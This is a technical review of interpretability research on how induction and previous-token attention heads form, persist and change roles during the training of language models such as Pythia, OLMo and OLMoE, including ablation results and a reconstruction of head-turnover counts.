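Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared nine runs at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each head, Trott averaged the attention it pays to the previous token in ordinary English stories, then took the highest-scoring head at each of 16 checkpoints. A single curve fitted to all 36 runs accounts for 95% of the variation in these scores. On this curve, the scores start to rise between steps 512 and 2,000.

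The rise must start a little earlier in some models, because Li found that the main previous-token heads in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M were already partly formed at step 512.

Larger models start slightly sooner, rise more steeply and reach a higher peak. The late start in the 14M model fits the late formation of its induction head. The timing varies much less between runs than the heads' positions do. Trott measured only attention, but didn't test whether these heads affect the models' predictions.

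Li tracked both weights and behaviour at 22 checkpoints of each model. A head's query and key weights combine into one matrix that determines how strongly any position attends to any other. Pythia encodes position by rotating part of each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. A head can use this rotation to distinguish "one before" from "one after", and Li measured how much of the rotating part of each head's matrix is sensitive to direction.

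Up to 0.5 billion tokens, every head's matrix looks random on this measure, with a value of about 0.50. Between steps 512 and 1,000, the main previous-token head jumps from the bottom 4% of heads in its model to the top 10% on this measure, and its attention score rises steeply. Because the weights and the behaviour change in the same interval, neither change can be used to predict the other at this resolution.

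The weights keep changing long after the circuit starts working. The direction-sensitive share in the previous-token head rises slowly to 0.578 by the end of training. On a related measure of rotational structure, the typical head falls from 0.61, the value for a random matrix, to 0.40 in one model and 0.45 in the other, while the previous-token heads stay high. Much of what distinguishes these heads in a finished model therefore comes from later changes in the other heads and did not cause the previous-token heads to specialise.

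This structure is also not strictly necessary. Li trained two-layer models on an artificial task that requires induction, with a penalty that removed the direction-sensitive part. Formation took about 1.4 times as long, but a previous-token head still formed by another route. In models that learn a separate vector for each position, forcing the matrix to be symmetric delayed formation from 600 steps to 1,740. These results come only from very small models, but they show that the solution found in trained weights may be the easiest for training to find and not the only one possible.

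### When do the two heads connect?

In Li's Pythia measurements, the overlap between the previous-token head's output and what the induction heads match on stays at its random level for the first 0.5 billion tokens. It then rises during the same part of training as the attention scores.

The sequence is clearer in a small language model. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer model with 3 million parameters and no feed-forward layers on part of the Pile. They divided its training into stages using a measure of how freely the weights can vary without raising the loss, then looked at what changed in each stage.

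| Steps | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns which token usually follows the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It starts to use position and learns common phrases of three or four tokens; the future circuit heads begin to connect |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and in-context learning improves |

In the small model, the connection starts to develop before the heads have their characteristic attention patterns. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Pythia result, because the same order could have occurred between steps 512 and 1,000, where there are no checkpoints. But the small model has a different architecture and took far more steps to form the circuit, so Pythia may not follow the same order.

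### An earlier change in the heads' outputs

In Pythia-1B, the outputs of the future induction head L4·H4 become more varied well before it performs induction. Xu measured this variety with the participation ratio on the induction screen's test sequences, which end on the second A.

To calculate the ratio, Xu collected the head's output at the final A in every sequence and found the independent directions these outputs lie in and the strength of each. Xu then squared the strengths, divided each square by their total to get shares, and took the entropy of those shares. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the participation ratio, which is an effective number of directions. Outputs along a single line give 1, and four equally strong directions give 4. Two directions with shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4.

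| Tokens (billions) | Participation ratio of L4·H4 | Induction ratio of L4·H4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.29 | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 299.89 | 28.3 | 181.6 |

Xu describes a roughly twelvefold lead, from 0.54 to 6.29 billion tokens. The missing checkpoints inflate this figure. Pythia-1B already had a strong induction head by 2.10 billion tokens, and if that head was L4·H4, the lead was at most about fourfold.

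The early rise also can't be a sign of induction itself. At 0.54 billion tokens, L4·H4's attention to the induction target was only a fifth of its attention to an average position. Its participation ratio then fell by half, just as it began attending more to the target than to an average position.

The test sequences probably explain this. An untrained head spreads its attention over up to 256 random tokens, so its output is an average that changes little from one sequence to the next. If the head starts to concentrate on one position whose token differs between sequences, its outputs vary much more. That position could hold B, but it could equally hold the current token or the one before it.

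The participation ratio therefore indicates specialisation in general. When Xu ranked heads by their ratio over all of training, attention sinks and general-purpose heads in the first two layers ranked above the induction heads. The ratio also rises in heads that later lose the induction pattern, then falls as they lose it.

Xu looks back from the ten final induction heads in the three models and reports that all of them had a raised ratio at or before the checkpoint where they passed the induction test. The paper also says that the ratio rose at least one checkpoint earlier in every case, but that can't be right for OLMoE, where at least one of the final heads already passes at the first public checkpoint. To forecast which heads become induction heads, one would have to start from every head with a high ratio at 0.54 billion tokens and count how many did.

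### A closer look at a 14-million-parameter model

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* retrained Pythia-14M and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. These checkpoints show when attention to repeated tokens begins to matter for prediction. At each checkpoint, the study sampled many slightly altered versions of the weights that still had a low loss on the Pile, then recorded their losses on sequences of random tokens followed by an exact repeat. If the losses on two tokens rise and fall together across the altered versions, training more on one should also help with the other.

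No two test sequences shared any tokens, so repeated tokens in different sequences had little in common except that copying predicts them. The link between their losses rose suddenly, peaked and then levelled off. Tokens in the first halves, where copying doesn't help, showed no such change.

The induction scores of the future induction heads began to rise just before this link did. We would expect this order if the heads first learn where to attend and the predictions soon come to depend on them. But the lag is short, and the study's graph caption describes the two as rising together.

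The same method gives a less clear date on natural text. In the public Pythia-14M, the link between tokens that complete a repeated pair starts to change at step 128 (0.27 billion tokens), which is too early for induction heads. The early change may reflect the model learning common pairs, since many repeated pairs in natural text are common ones that a model can predict from stored statistics.

A separate experiment suggests that the model becomes ready for induction before induction scores rise. The study trained a 3-million-parameter model several times with the same starting weights and data order. In each run, it quadrupled the loss on tokens that completed a repeated pair during a different 500-step period. Without this change, induction heads formed at about step 7,000.

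Extra weight before step 1,500 delayed induction or prevented stable induction heads from forming. Between steps 2,000 and 2,500 it had little effect on the timing, but after step 4,000 it made the heads form earlier, as early as step 5,000. Something must have changed by then that let the model benefit from the extra signal. The change could be the early connection between heads that Hoogland and colleagues observed, but the experiment didn't test this.

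### Why is the change abrupt?

Several parts that each improve smoothly can produce a sudden change when they depend on one another. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, using a two-layer model without feed-forward layers. Each sequence contained images of two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then another image of one of those characters. The model had to give the matching label. The labels were random in every sequence, so it couldn't memorise the answers.

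The loss first settled on a plateau where the model chose between the two labels at random, then fell quickly to nearly zero as induction heads formed. To find out which parts caused the plateau, Singh and colleagues trained a version of the model with a single active head in the second layer. They fixed some of its internal activations throughout training at the values a working circuit would produce, so the model had to learn only the remaining parts.

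| Already working from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whole circuit | Plateau, then a fall over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| Whole previous-token head | Matching and copying | Sharper fall, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a fall over about 50,000 steps |
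| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth |

They concluded that three parts interact: the previous-token head, the match between the induction head's query and its keys, and the copying of the attended label to the output. Earlier accounts focused on the first two and treated copying as easy.

A simple calculation shows how such a plateau arises. Suppose the circuit's three parts have strengths a, b and c, and its output is their product. If the target output is 1 and the loss is ½(1 − abc)², gradient descent raises a at the rate (1 − abc) × bc. When all three strengths start at 0.1, bc is only 0.01, so a grows very slowly, as do b and c.

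The strengths take about 8.1 units of time to reach 0.5, while the loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.38. They reach 0.9 1.4 units later, by which time the loss has dropped to 0.04. If b and c equal 1 from the start, a reaches 0.9 in 2.2 units and the loss falls without a plateau.

The parts can also respond differently to changes in the data. When Singh and colleagues added more classes of character, the model took longer to learn matching but not copying, while adding more labels slowed only copying. Each change delayed the abrupt fall in loss. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction in language models by making copying harder, but they didn't train any language models to test this.

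Some evidence from a larger language model suggests that the parts depend on each other. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained a 127-million-parameter model on English, then copied selected parts of it into untrained models. They trained the resulting models on other English text, with new embeddings and a new tokenizer, and measured how much of the first model's head start each set of parts provided after 30 million words.

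| Parts copied | Share of the head start |
|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 14% |
| Two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 15% |
| Layer 0 and the four induction heads | 39% |
| Layer 0 and the two previous-token heads | 64% |
| Layer 0 and all six heads | 79% |

Layer 0 and the six heads together provide far more than the sum of their separate contributions. One reason is that the feed-forward part of layer 0 adds nearly the same vector at every position, and the previous-token heads use this vector to attend by position alone. When Fittschen and colleagues removed the feed-forward part's output from the trained model, one head's previous-token score fell from 0.99 to 0.03. When they kept only the constant component of that output, the score was 1.00. Real models therefore need at least one part that the textbook circuit leaves out.

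The previous-token heads also seem more useful to have in advance than the induction heads. With layer 0, the four induction heads gave barely more of a head start than six randomly chosen heads, which gave 37%.

A second theory holds that the abrupt change happens within the previous-token head. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) analysed a single-layer network that must output the token before each position. They worked out which attention pattern best balances fitting the data against keeping the weights small, for a given number of training sequences.

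With softmax, the usual normalising function in transformers, the best attention pattern switches suddenly from even attention to previous-token attention once there is enough data. The amount of data required grows slightly faster than the sequence length. Without softmax, the theory predicts that previous-token attention develops gradually. Small trained networks behaved as predicted in both cases, and those with softmax switched at about 300 sequences.

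Lavie and colleagues conclude that the softmax transition happens without warning, but their theory compares networks fully trained on different amounts of data, not successive steps of one run. A single run can still pass through intermediate stages, as Pythia does with its previous-token heads at step 512.

The two explanations are compatible, but they differ on whether a previous-token head would form abruptly by itself. In their main experiments, Singh and colleagues isolated matching and copying but not the previous-token head, so their results don't answer this question. Training language models with and without softmax attention, and saving checkpoints often, would test the second explanation more directly.

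### Can early weights show which head will win?

In a test planned before collecting the data, Li checked whether the main previous-token head stands out in its weights before it forms. The head didn't stand out in either Pythia model. At step 512, its direction-sensitive share ranked near the bottom, so choosing the highest-ranked head would have missed it. The test covers only one kind of measurement and one previous-token head per model, and Li didn't try to predict the induction heads.

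Singh and colleagues had some success with a different approach to predicting which heads would form first in their small model. They trained the model repeatedly from the same starting weights, each time with only one of its eight second-layer heads active. Every head could learn the task alone. The head that learned fastest alone was also the first to form, and the strongest, when all eight trained together. But the second head to form in the full model had been the third slowest alone, perhaps because the first head's presence changed what the others learned. The method required a separate training run for each head, and the result comes from a single network.

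The random starting weights of a language model's layers don't alone determine which heads become induction heads. Fittschen and colleagues trained a model three times from the same initial layer weights, changing the embeddings, data order and tokenizer between runs. Twelve different heads passed their induction threshold across the three runs, and no head passed in more than one. When the layers came from a model that already had an induction circuit, mostly the same heads performed induction in every run, so an existing circuit can determine which heads are used. Because the embeddings, data order and tokenizer changed together, the experiment doesn't show which of them affected the outcome.

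## Do the same heads carry induction to the end of training?

Some early induction heads keep the pattern to the end of training, but many lose it, and other heads acquire it long after the formation window. The most direct evidence comes from Xu's study of Pythia-1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Across the three models, eleven heads passed the induction test at the first checkpoint where any head did. At the end of training, only five of the eleven still passed, along with five other heads. Xu doesn't report these counts, but they follow from the reported overlaps between the early and final sets and other figures in the paper.

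### Heads that change function in Pythia-160M

Tigges and colleagues followed up to five of the strongest heads for each of several functions in Pythia-160M through all 300 billion tokens of training, and found that some heads lost functions they had acquired. In earlier studies of this kind, which covered at most 50 million tokens, heads seemed to keep their functions once they had acquired them.

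L4·H6 became a name-mover head, which copies the correct name in sentences about two people, after about 4 billion tokens. It suddenly stopped doing this at about 30 billion tokens. L5·H9 was the model's main successor head, which promotes the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this ability towards the end of training, as L11·H0 was getting better at it.

None of these three is an induction head. Tigges and colleagues also plotted the model's top induction heads, but they don't describe any swap among these heads in the text. Their examples make turnover among induction heads plausible but don't show that it happens.

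The scoring may also exaggerate how suddenly L4·H6 changed. To score a name-mover head, the team calculated what the head would write if it attended perfectly to a name, then checked whether that name ranked among the top five tokens. A name that slips from fifth place to sixth counts as a complete failure, so a head that weakens gradually can appear to stop suddenly.

### Are larger models more stable?

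Tigges and colleagues also measured how much whole task circuits changed during training, for four tasks in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they used Jaccard overlap to compare the heads and feed-forward layers in the current circuit with those in earlier circuits, and smoothed the results over time.

Larger models generally had higher overlap and fewer sudden drops. The curves for the 70M and 160M models fluctuated the most. Early stability did not guarantee later stability, since the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" changed considerably late in training.

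Some of the larger models' stability may come from the size of their circuits. Bigger models tended to have bigger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task, and replacing one component reduces the overlap less in a bigger circuit. Replacing one component in a circuit of ten gives an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82, while replacing one in a circuit of fifty gives 49/51, or 0.96.

Circuit size also fluctuated within each run, which lowers the overlap even if no component drops out. A circuit that grows from 20 components to 30 while keeping the original 20 has an overlap of 0.67 with its earlier version.

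In a separate comparison, overlap with the final circuit rose unevenly during training. Tigges and colleagues interpret this as a slow drift towards that circuit. But less training remains after later checkpoints, so we would expect the overlap to rise even if components kept changing at a constant rate.

We can't infer from these curves how stable the induction heads were, because the circuits include every kind of head as well as feed-forward layers, and two of the four tasks depend mostly on feed-forward layers.

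### Screening every head afresh

Xu tested induction directly, screening every head at eight to ten checkpoints per model. The overlap between the first set of induction heads and the final set was 0.33 in both Pythia-1B and OLMo 1B, and 0.29 in OLMoE.

The table shows some of the heads behind these figures. "First set" means the first checkpoint where any head passes the threshold of 50. This happens at about 6 billion tokens in Pythia-1B and 20 billion in OLMoE. For OLMo 1B, Xu's text gives about 10 billion, but the paper's table of final heads includes one that already passes at 2 billion.

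| Model | Head | Induction ratio at first set | Ratio at end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | L4·H4 | 172 | 182 | Stayed |
| Pythia-1B | L5·H7 | 164 | About 50 | Weakened |
| Pythia-1B | L7·H0 | Below 50 | 113 | Joined |
| OLMo 1B | L12·H8 | 1 | 56 | Joined |
| OLMoE | L7·H15 | 165 | 3 | Lost the pattern |
| OLMoE | L6·H1 | 156 | 1 | Lost the pattern |
| OLMoE | L10·H2 | 59 | 20 | Weakened |
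| OLMoE | L9·H8 | 25 | 165 | Joined |

OLMoE provides the clearest evidence that heads can lose the induction role, because L7·H15 and L6·H1 had the highest ratios of any heads in its first set. L7·H15's ratio of 165 means it put between 39% and 65% of its attention on the induction target, depending on which baseline Xu used. By the end of training, that share had fallen to about 1%.

The other losses are less complete, as both heads still attend to the target at the end of training. L5·H7 was nearly as strong as L4·H4 in Pythia-1B's first set and ended at about the threshold, with roughly a sixth to a fifth of its attention on the target. L10·H2 in OLMoE was never far above the threshold and ended with 7% or 8% of its attention on the target.

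Losing the attention pattern also doesn't always mean that a head stops contributing to copying, as Xu's later ablations of OLMoE's heads show.

### One number, two processes

An overlap of about one-third sounds like the same amount of turnover in each model, but it can come from adding heads, losing heads or both. If E heads pass early, F heads pass at the end and S heads are in both sets, the overlap is

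J = S / (E + F − S)

Xu doesn't list the early sets, but other figures in the paper are enough to work out their sizes. In Pythia-1B, at least five heads pass at the first successful checkpoint and three pass at the end. L7·H0 is in the final set but not the early one, so the two sets share at most two heads. An overlap of 0.33 is possible only if there are five early heads and two are shared (2/6). Three early heads therefore dropped out, which matches Xu's count.

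OLMo 1B also has three final heads but lost none of its early ones, so its 0.33 must mean that one of the three was an early head. This makes 2 billion tokens the more likely date for its first set.

OLMoE has at least five early heads and four final ones. The overlap of 0.29 is consistent with exactly five early heads, two of which are also final heads, because that gives two shared heads out of seven distinct ones (2/7). Three early heads must then have dropped out, and the paper identifies three: L7·H15, L6·H1 and L10·H2.

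| Reconstructed count | Pythia-1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early heads | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Final heads | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| In both sets | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Dropped out | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Joined | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Overlap | 2/6 | 1/3 | 2/7 |

Pythia-1B and OLMo 1B have the same overlap for almost opposite reasons. Pythia-1B lost three of its five early heads and gained one, whereas OLMo 1B kept its only early head and gained two. OLMoE both lost and gained heads, so it comes closest of the three to simply replacing early heads with new ones.

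The reconstruction also suggests that OLMoE's two-thirds milestone at 41 billion tokens means three of its final heads had passed, since two had already passed at 20 billion.

Attention sinks make it even clearer that a low overlap doesn't show that heads were lost. In Pythia-1B, the number of sinks rose from 7 to 63, and none of the original 7 dropped out. The overlap between the two sets is still only 7/63, or 0.11, much lower than for the induction heads. In OLMo 1B, the number rose from 11 to 202, again with no losses, so the overlap is 0.05.

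A simple count of heads has the opposite problem, because it can miss turnover. In OLMoE, the number of heads that attended mainly to the current token rose from 37 in the early set to 44 in the final one, but 22 of the original heads dropped out and 29 others joined.

Reporting two fractions would avoid both problems. Persistence, the share of early heads that are still in the final set, is two-fifths in Pythia-1B and OLMoE but one out of one in OLMo 1B. Recruitment, the share of final heads that weren't in the early set, is one-third in Pythia-1B, two-thirds in OLMo 1B and one-half in OLMoE.

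The overlap is also far higher than chance would produce. If Pythia-1B's three final induction heads were chosen at random from its 128 heads, the probability that at least two would be among the five early heads would be about 0.4%. An early induction head is therefore much more likely than an average head to be an induction head at the end of training, though it may well drop out.

### What the endpoints miss

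A comparison of the first and final sets misses any head that joins after the first checkpoint and drops out before the last. OLMo 1B must have had at least one such head, since not all the heads that passed at 23 billion tokens are in the final set. Xu describes OLMo 1B as only adding heads, which is true of the two endpoints but not of the whole run.

The result also depends on which checkpoint is used as the starting point. Xu's main screen of Pythia-1B skipped the checkpoint at 2.1 billion tokens, when at least one head already had a ratio of 125. If that was the only head above the threshold and it stayed there until the end, starting from that checkpoint would still give an overlap of 1/3, but Pythia-1B would seem to have added two heads and lost none. If the head instead fell below the threshold by the end, the overlap would be zero.

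Even a head that persists may not remain the strongest. L4·H4 had ratios of 151 at 21 billion tokens and 148 at 80 billion, while the highest ratio of any head in the model at 42 billion was 192. L4·H4 could have risen briefly and fallen back, but more likely another head temporarily had a higher ratio.

More heads start performing induction long after the formation window. The final set of induction heads was still incomplete at 21 billion tokens in Pythia-1B, 838 billion in OLMoE and 1.35 trillion in OLMo 1B.

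### How much can three runs establish?

Xu repeated the comparison with thresholds from 30 to 100, and the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5, so the turnover is unlikely to come only from heads with ratios near 50. But with sets this small, swapping one more head can move the overlap from one end of that range to the other.

A small change in the threshold can also change the result, even if the heads don't change. For example, a threshold of 60 would exclude L12·H8 from OLMo 1B's final set. If the early head still passed, the overlap would rise from 1/3 to 1/2.

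Each of the three models comes from a single training run, so the results can't show how much turnover is typical for its architecture and data. Xu expects the particular heads that join or drop out to differ between runs, and thinks only the general pattern is likely to recur. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) provides some support, reporting that in ten Pythia-160M runs, the smallest set of heads sufficient for a task often changed size while accuracy barely changed.

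A head's ratio on Xu's test could also fall even if the head still performs induction on longer repeats. The test sequences deliberately repeat only one token, A, and the test measures attention to the B that followed A the first time. A head might learn to attend to what came next only after two or three tokens match, since a longer match is better evidence of a real repeat. Xu checked that OLMoE's final heads perform induction on natural text, but didn't run the same check at earlier checkpoints.

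Yin and Steinhardt provide evidence that this can't explain every loss. They tested the deduplicated Pythia models on random sequences of 50 tokens followed by an exact repeat, so a head that needed a longer match would still score well. In all seven models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, some heads formed at about the same time as the main induction heads and had similar scores at first, but their scores gradually fell. These heads later became function-vector heads.

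Independent evidence matters here because Xu is the only author of the three-model study. Yin and Steinhardt used a different test and mostly different models, and also found strong induction heads that lost the pattern. But they selected heads by their final roles, so their results can't be used to estimate what share of early induction heads dropped out.

### Stable averages and a stable set

The overall strength of induction changes much less than the set of heads that carry it. Yin and Steinhardt averaged induction scores over the top 2% of heads, chosen again at each checkpoint, and found that the averages levelled off or declined slightly after their early rise. The top 2% is about 20 heads in the 6.9B model but only two or three in Pythia-1B.

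A flat average like this can hide some heads replacing others. A slight decline is just as ambiguous, because the same heads may have weakened or weaker new heads may have replaced stronger ones. Pythia-1B's reconstructed counts suggest that some heads may also drop out without being replaced, leaving the model with fewer strong induction heads than it had early on.

In one case, the set didn't change. Xu examined a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-style model trained for 17,600 steps on web text from the FineWeb collection, then for 8,000 more on OpenWebText. The same five heads, L7·H4 and L8·H5, H6, H8 and H10, passed the threshold at the end of both phases, an overlap of 1.00. Their ratios stayed roughly constant throughout the second phase.

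This shows that a change of training data doesn't necessarily disrupt established induction heads, at least when both datasets are English web text. It is only weak evidence against turnover over a whole run, because Xu puts the second phase at about 0.5 billion tokens, while the first and final sets in the other three models are 294 billion to 5.1 trillion tokens apart. The comparison also starts from an already well-trained model, so it would miss any heads that had dropped out earlier.

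### Following heads through copied layers

Duplicating a model's layers during training makes it possible to see what happens to several copies of the same induction head. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) grew a model from four layers to 36. At each growth step, they duplicated the middle four layers, along with the optimizer's running averages for those weights. The copies started out identical and then trained independently. The finished model had the same architecture as an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model that they trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

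The twelve heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the finished model, the top 2% of its 576 heads, all trace back through the duplications to four heads in the original four-layer model.

Most of the strongest final heads inherited induction from an early head. Ten of the twelve descend from two of these ancestors, L2·H9 and L2·H10, which already had high scores before the first duplication (at about 6.5 billion tokens, according to the training schedule). The other two came from ancestors that scored low at first, and the induction pattern developed later in their descendants.

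Each duplication in the growth method adds one more copy of each of the four original layers, so the finished model has nine versions of layer 2, at layers 2, 6, 10 and so on up to 34. Seven of the nine versions of L2·H9 are among the final twelve heads, along with three of the nine versions of L2·H10.

The other eight versions didn't necessarily lose induction. The original L2·H10, for example, kept a high score but narrowly missed the top twelve. Selecting a fixed number of heads can exclude a head because its copies improved, even if its own score hardly changed.

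These results show that an induction head can keep the pattern for more than 90 billion tokens while the network around it grows to nine times its original depth. The early duplications disrupted the model's prefix matching, which recovered quickly with further training. The inherited heads evidently adapted to their new positions, or the surrounding layers adapted to them.

All ten inherited heads descend from just two heads, so they are not independent cases of persistence. The newest copies also had much less time to change than the oldest. According to the training schedule, the last duplication came at about 69 billion tokens, leaving those copies only 31 billion tokens to diverge. Kapl and colleagues trained one model of each type at this size, so they can't say how often another run would produce the same pattern.

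Backward tracing misses early induction heads that later lost the pattern. For example, a third early induction head would not appear among the four ancestors if all nine of its versions had lost it. Kapl and colleagues traced the twelve strongest final heads of the ordinary 3B model in the same way, so those results have the same limitation. To measure persistence in the grown model, they would need to start with all 64 heads in the four-layer version and follow every descendant forward.

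## What becomes of heads that stop, and why does induction survive?

Heads that lose the induction pattern can become attention sinks, duplicate-token heads or function-vector heads. In ablation tests, the heads that became sinks no longer contributed measurably to induction, but a head that became a duplicate-token head still did, so a head can lose the induction pattern and remain part of the circuit. It is less clear why models keep copying while their heads change. Several heads often share the work of induction, at least in small models, but nobody has tested whether this preserves induction in a large one.

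### Removing the same heads early and late

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that ablating an induction head shows only whether the model needs it at the checkpoint tested. Xu's evidence is useful because it covers two checkpoints. Xu removes fading heads, which passed the induction test early but not at the end, at the first checkpoint where any head passed and at the final checkpoint.

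Xu set the heads' outputs to zero and counted how often the model still ranked B first on the synthetic sequences. For the final checkpoint, Xu also removed random heads from the same layers, using four to eight random draws. The z-score is the number of standard deviations between the effect of removing the chosen heads and the average effect of removing random ones. For example, removing L3·H15 from OLMoE lowered the rate of ranking B first by 3.2 percentage points, while the random removals lowered it by 0.48 on average with a standard deviation of 0.48, so z is about −5.6.

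| Model | Heads removed | Change at formation (points) | Change at the end (points) | z at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | Three fading heads, later sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Pythia-1B | Three final induction heads | Not given | −3.8 | −2.9 |
| OLMoE | Fading heads, as a group | −10.3 | −4.0 | Negative |
| OLMoE | L6·H1, later a duplicate-token head | Not given | −3.1 | −5.5 |
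| OLMoE | L10·H2, later a sink | Not given | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| OLMoE | Induction heads that joined late | −1.7 | −4.3 | Negative |
| OLMoE | L3·H15, always a duplicate-token head | Not given | −3.2 | −5.6 |

The finished models do badly on this test even with every head in place. Pythia-1B gets 81 of the 2,000 sequences right (4.05%), and OLMoE gets 96 (4.80%). A loss of 3.1 points is therefore about two-thirds of what OLMoE gets right, while a gain of 0.3 points in Pythia-1B is only six sequences.

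The largest possible drop also differs between the two columns, because removing heads can't lower accuracy by more than the model's score at the time. Both models must therefore have scored above 10% when their induction heads first passed the test. Their accuracy has since fallen by more than half, so the induction capability weakened on this test, although Xu describes it as stable.

The models may have kept the ability to copy and learned to discount a single repeated token. On longer repeats, Li measured a loss of only 0.52 in the fully trained Pythia-410M. The surviving ability is better described as copying when the evidence for a repeat is strong.

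### Attention sinks

Pythia-1B's three fading heads all became attention sinks. They were important at 6 billion tokens, but by the end of training, removing them had no more effect than removing random heads. In OLMoE, L10·H2 also became a sink, and removing it caused a drop of only 0.3 points.

These heads differ in how much they attend to the first token. L10·H2's attention to it is 585 times the baseline, compared with 83 to 184 times for Pythia-1B's three heads. If the baseline is a head's average attention to other positions, the first token receives about 70% of L10·H2's attention and roughly 25% to 42% of the attention of each Pythia-1B head.

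Xu concludes that heads that become sinks leave the induction circuit. But many heads that still perform induction also count as sinks, such as L11·H14 in Pythia-410M. All eight heads in layer 4 of the finished Pythia-1B count as sinks, including L4·H4, the model's strongest induction head. In OLMo 1B, all sixteen heads in layer 4 are sinks, including L4·H12, one of the two heads that account for nearly all of that model's performance on the test.

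One possible explanation is that an induction head attends mostly to the first token when it finds nothing to copy. If it found the match in some test sequences and missed it in others, its average attention would be high for both the first token and B. The sink label alone therefore cannot establish whether a head has stopped contributing. The evidence for that comes from ablations of four heads in two models.

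Sinks became common much later than induction heads did:

| Tokens (billions) | Pythia-1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10.9% | | |
| 20–23 | | 0% | 3.5% |
| 80 | 46.1% | | |
| 104–117 | | 7.4% | 42.2% |
| 264 | | 70.3% | |
| 300 | 57.8% | | |
| 419 | | | 50.8% |
| 1,350–1,677 | | 80.9% | 71.5% |
| End of training, if later | | 80.9% | 75.8% |

The figures are shares of all heads in each model. Pythia-1B passed 10% by 6 billion tokens, OLMoE by 41 billion and OLMo 1B by 264 billion. OLMo 1B's share jumped from 7% to 70% between two consecutive sampled checkpoints, while the other two rose more gradually. Xu attributes the difference between the two OLMo models' curves to architecture, since both trained on the same kind of data, but each curve comes from a single run.

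Sinks appeared first in the middle layers and spread outwards. No model had sinks in its first two layers at any checkpoint. The paper is inconsistent about when sinks first appeared in OLMo 1B. One passage puts the first sink at 10 billion tokens, but the counts by layer show none at 52 billion.

The spread of sinks may partly explain why some induction heads fade, since attention that goes to the first token is not available for the induction target. It can't be the whole explanation, because most of OLMo 1B's heads became sinks, yet its one early induction head still passed the induction test at the end.

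### Duplicate-token heads

OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads instead became duplicate-token heads. L6·H1's induction ratio fell from 156 to 1 while its duplicate-token ratio rose to 226, so it now attends to the first A rather than to B. L7·H15 made the same change and ended with a duplicate-token ratio of 150.

L6·H1 remained important. Removing it from the finished model lowered performance by 3.1 points, compared with 0.3 for L10·H2, the fading head that became a sink. Both heads are in the same model, so a general difference between OLMoE and Pythia-1B can't explain the contrast.

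L3·H15 is further evidence that duplicate-token heads can contribute to induction. It was a duplicate-token head at every checkpoint, yet removing it reduced performance by 3.2 points. Its induction ratio never exceeded 1, so a screen for the induction pattern would miss it.

Xu explains these results by describing duplicate detection as a step in the induction circuit. The textbook circuit has no such step, since the previous-token head's output lets the induction head attend directly to B. A duplicate-token head can't supply B by itself, because the residual stream at the first A contains no information about B, which the model had not yet read.

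The head must therefore help indirectly. For instance, it could pass on the position of the first A, and a head in a later layer could then attend to the next position. L6·H1 could help three of OLMoE's four final induction heads this way (L7·H0, L9·H8 and L12·H14), but not L5·H10, which is in an earlier layer. Xu didn't trace the connection, so L6·H1 may help by some other route.

The evidence for this outcome is also narrow. Only OLMoE has fading heads that became duplicate-token heads, and Xu removed only one of them individually. L7·H15's own contribution is unknown because Xu reports removing it only as part of the group. OLMo 1B had no clear case of a fading induction head, so it can't show whether the outcome depends on architecture or data.

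### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt found a third outcome in Pythia, where some fading heads became function-vector heads, which encode the task shown in a prompt. To find such heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts with ten correct examples of a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced the head's output with that average. A head's function-vector score is how much this replacement moves the model towards the right answer, averaged over 37 tasks.

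Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens, long after the induction heads. Their scores then kept rising until the end of training. Many of the heads with the highest scores had been induction heads, and they lost the induction pattern as their function-vector scores rose.

Yin and Steinhardt don't report how many heads changed roles; they write "many" in one place and "some" in another. They plotted the top 2% of heads in each model, or about 63 function-vector heads across all seven models, with about 40 of them in the two largest. At most about 63 heads in their sample could therefore have changed roles, and the number may be much smaller.

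A count would also need a comparison group. If many heads in the middle layers had high induction scores early in training, some future function-vector heads would be among them by chance. To show that induction heads are especially likely to become function-vector heads, researchers would have to track all the early induction heads through training and compare them with other heads in the same layers.

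Yin and Steinhardt report that heads change from induction to function-vector but not the reverse, because none of the top induction heads had a high function-vector score earlier in training. This evidence is weaker than it seems, since most strong induction heads form long before any function-vector head exists and so could not have been function-vector heads first. Heads that become induction heads late, such as L7·H0 in Pythia-1B, would be a better test, but the paper doesn't discuss them separately.

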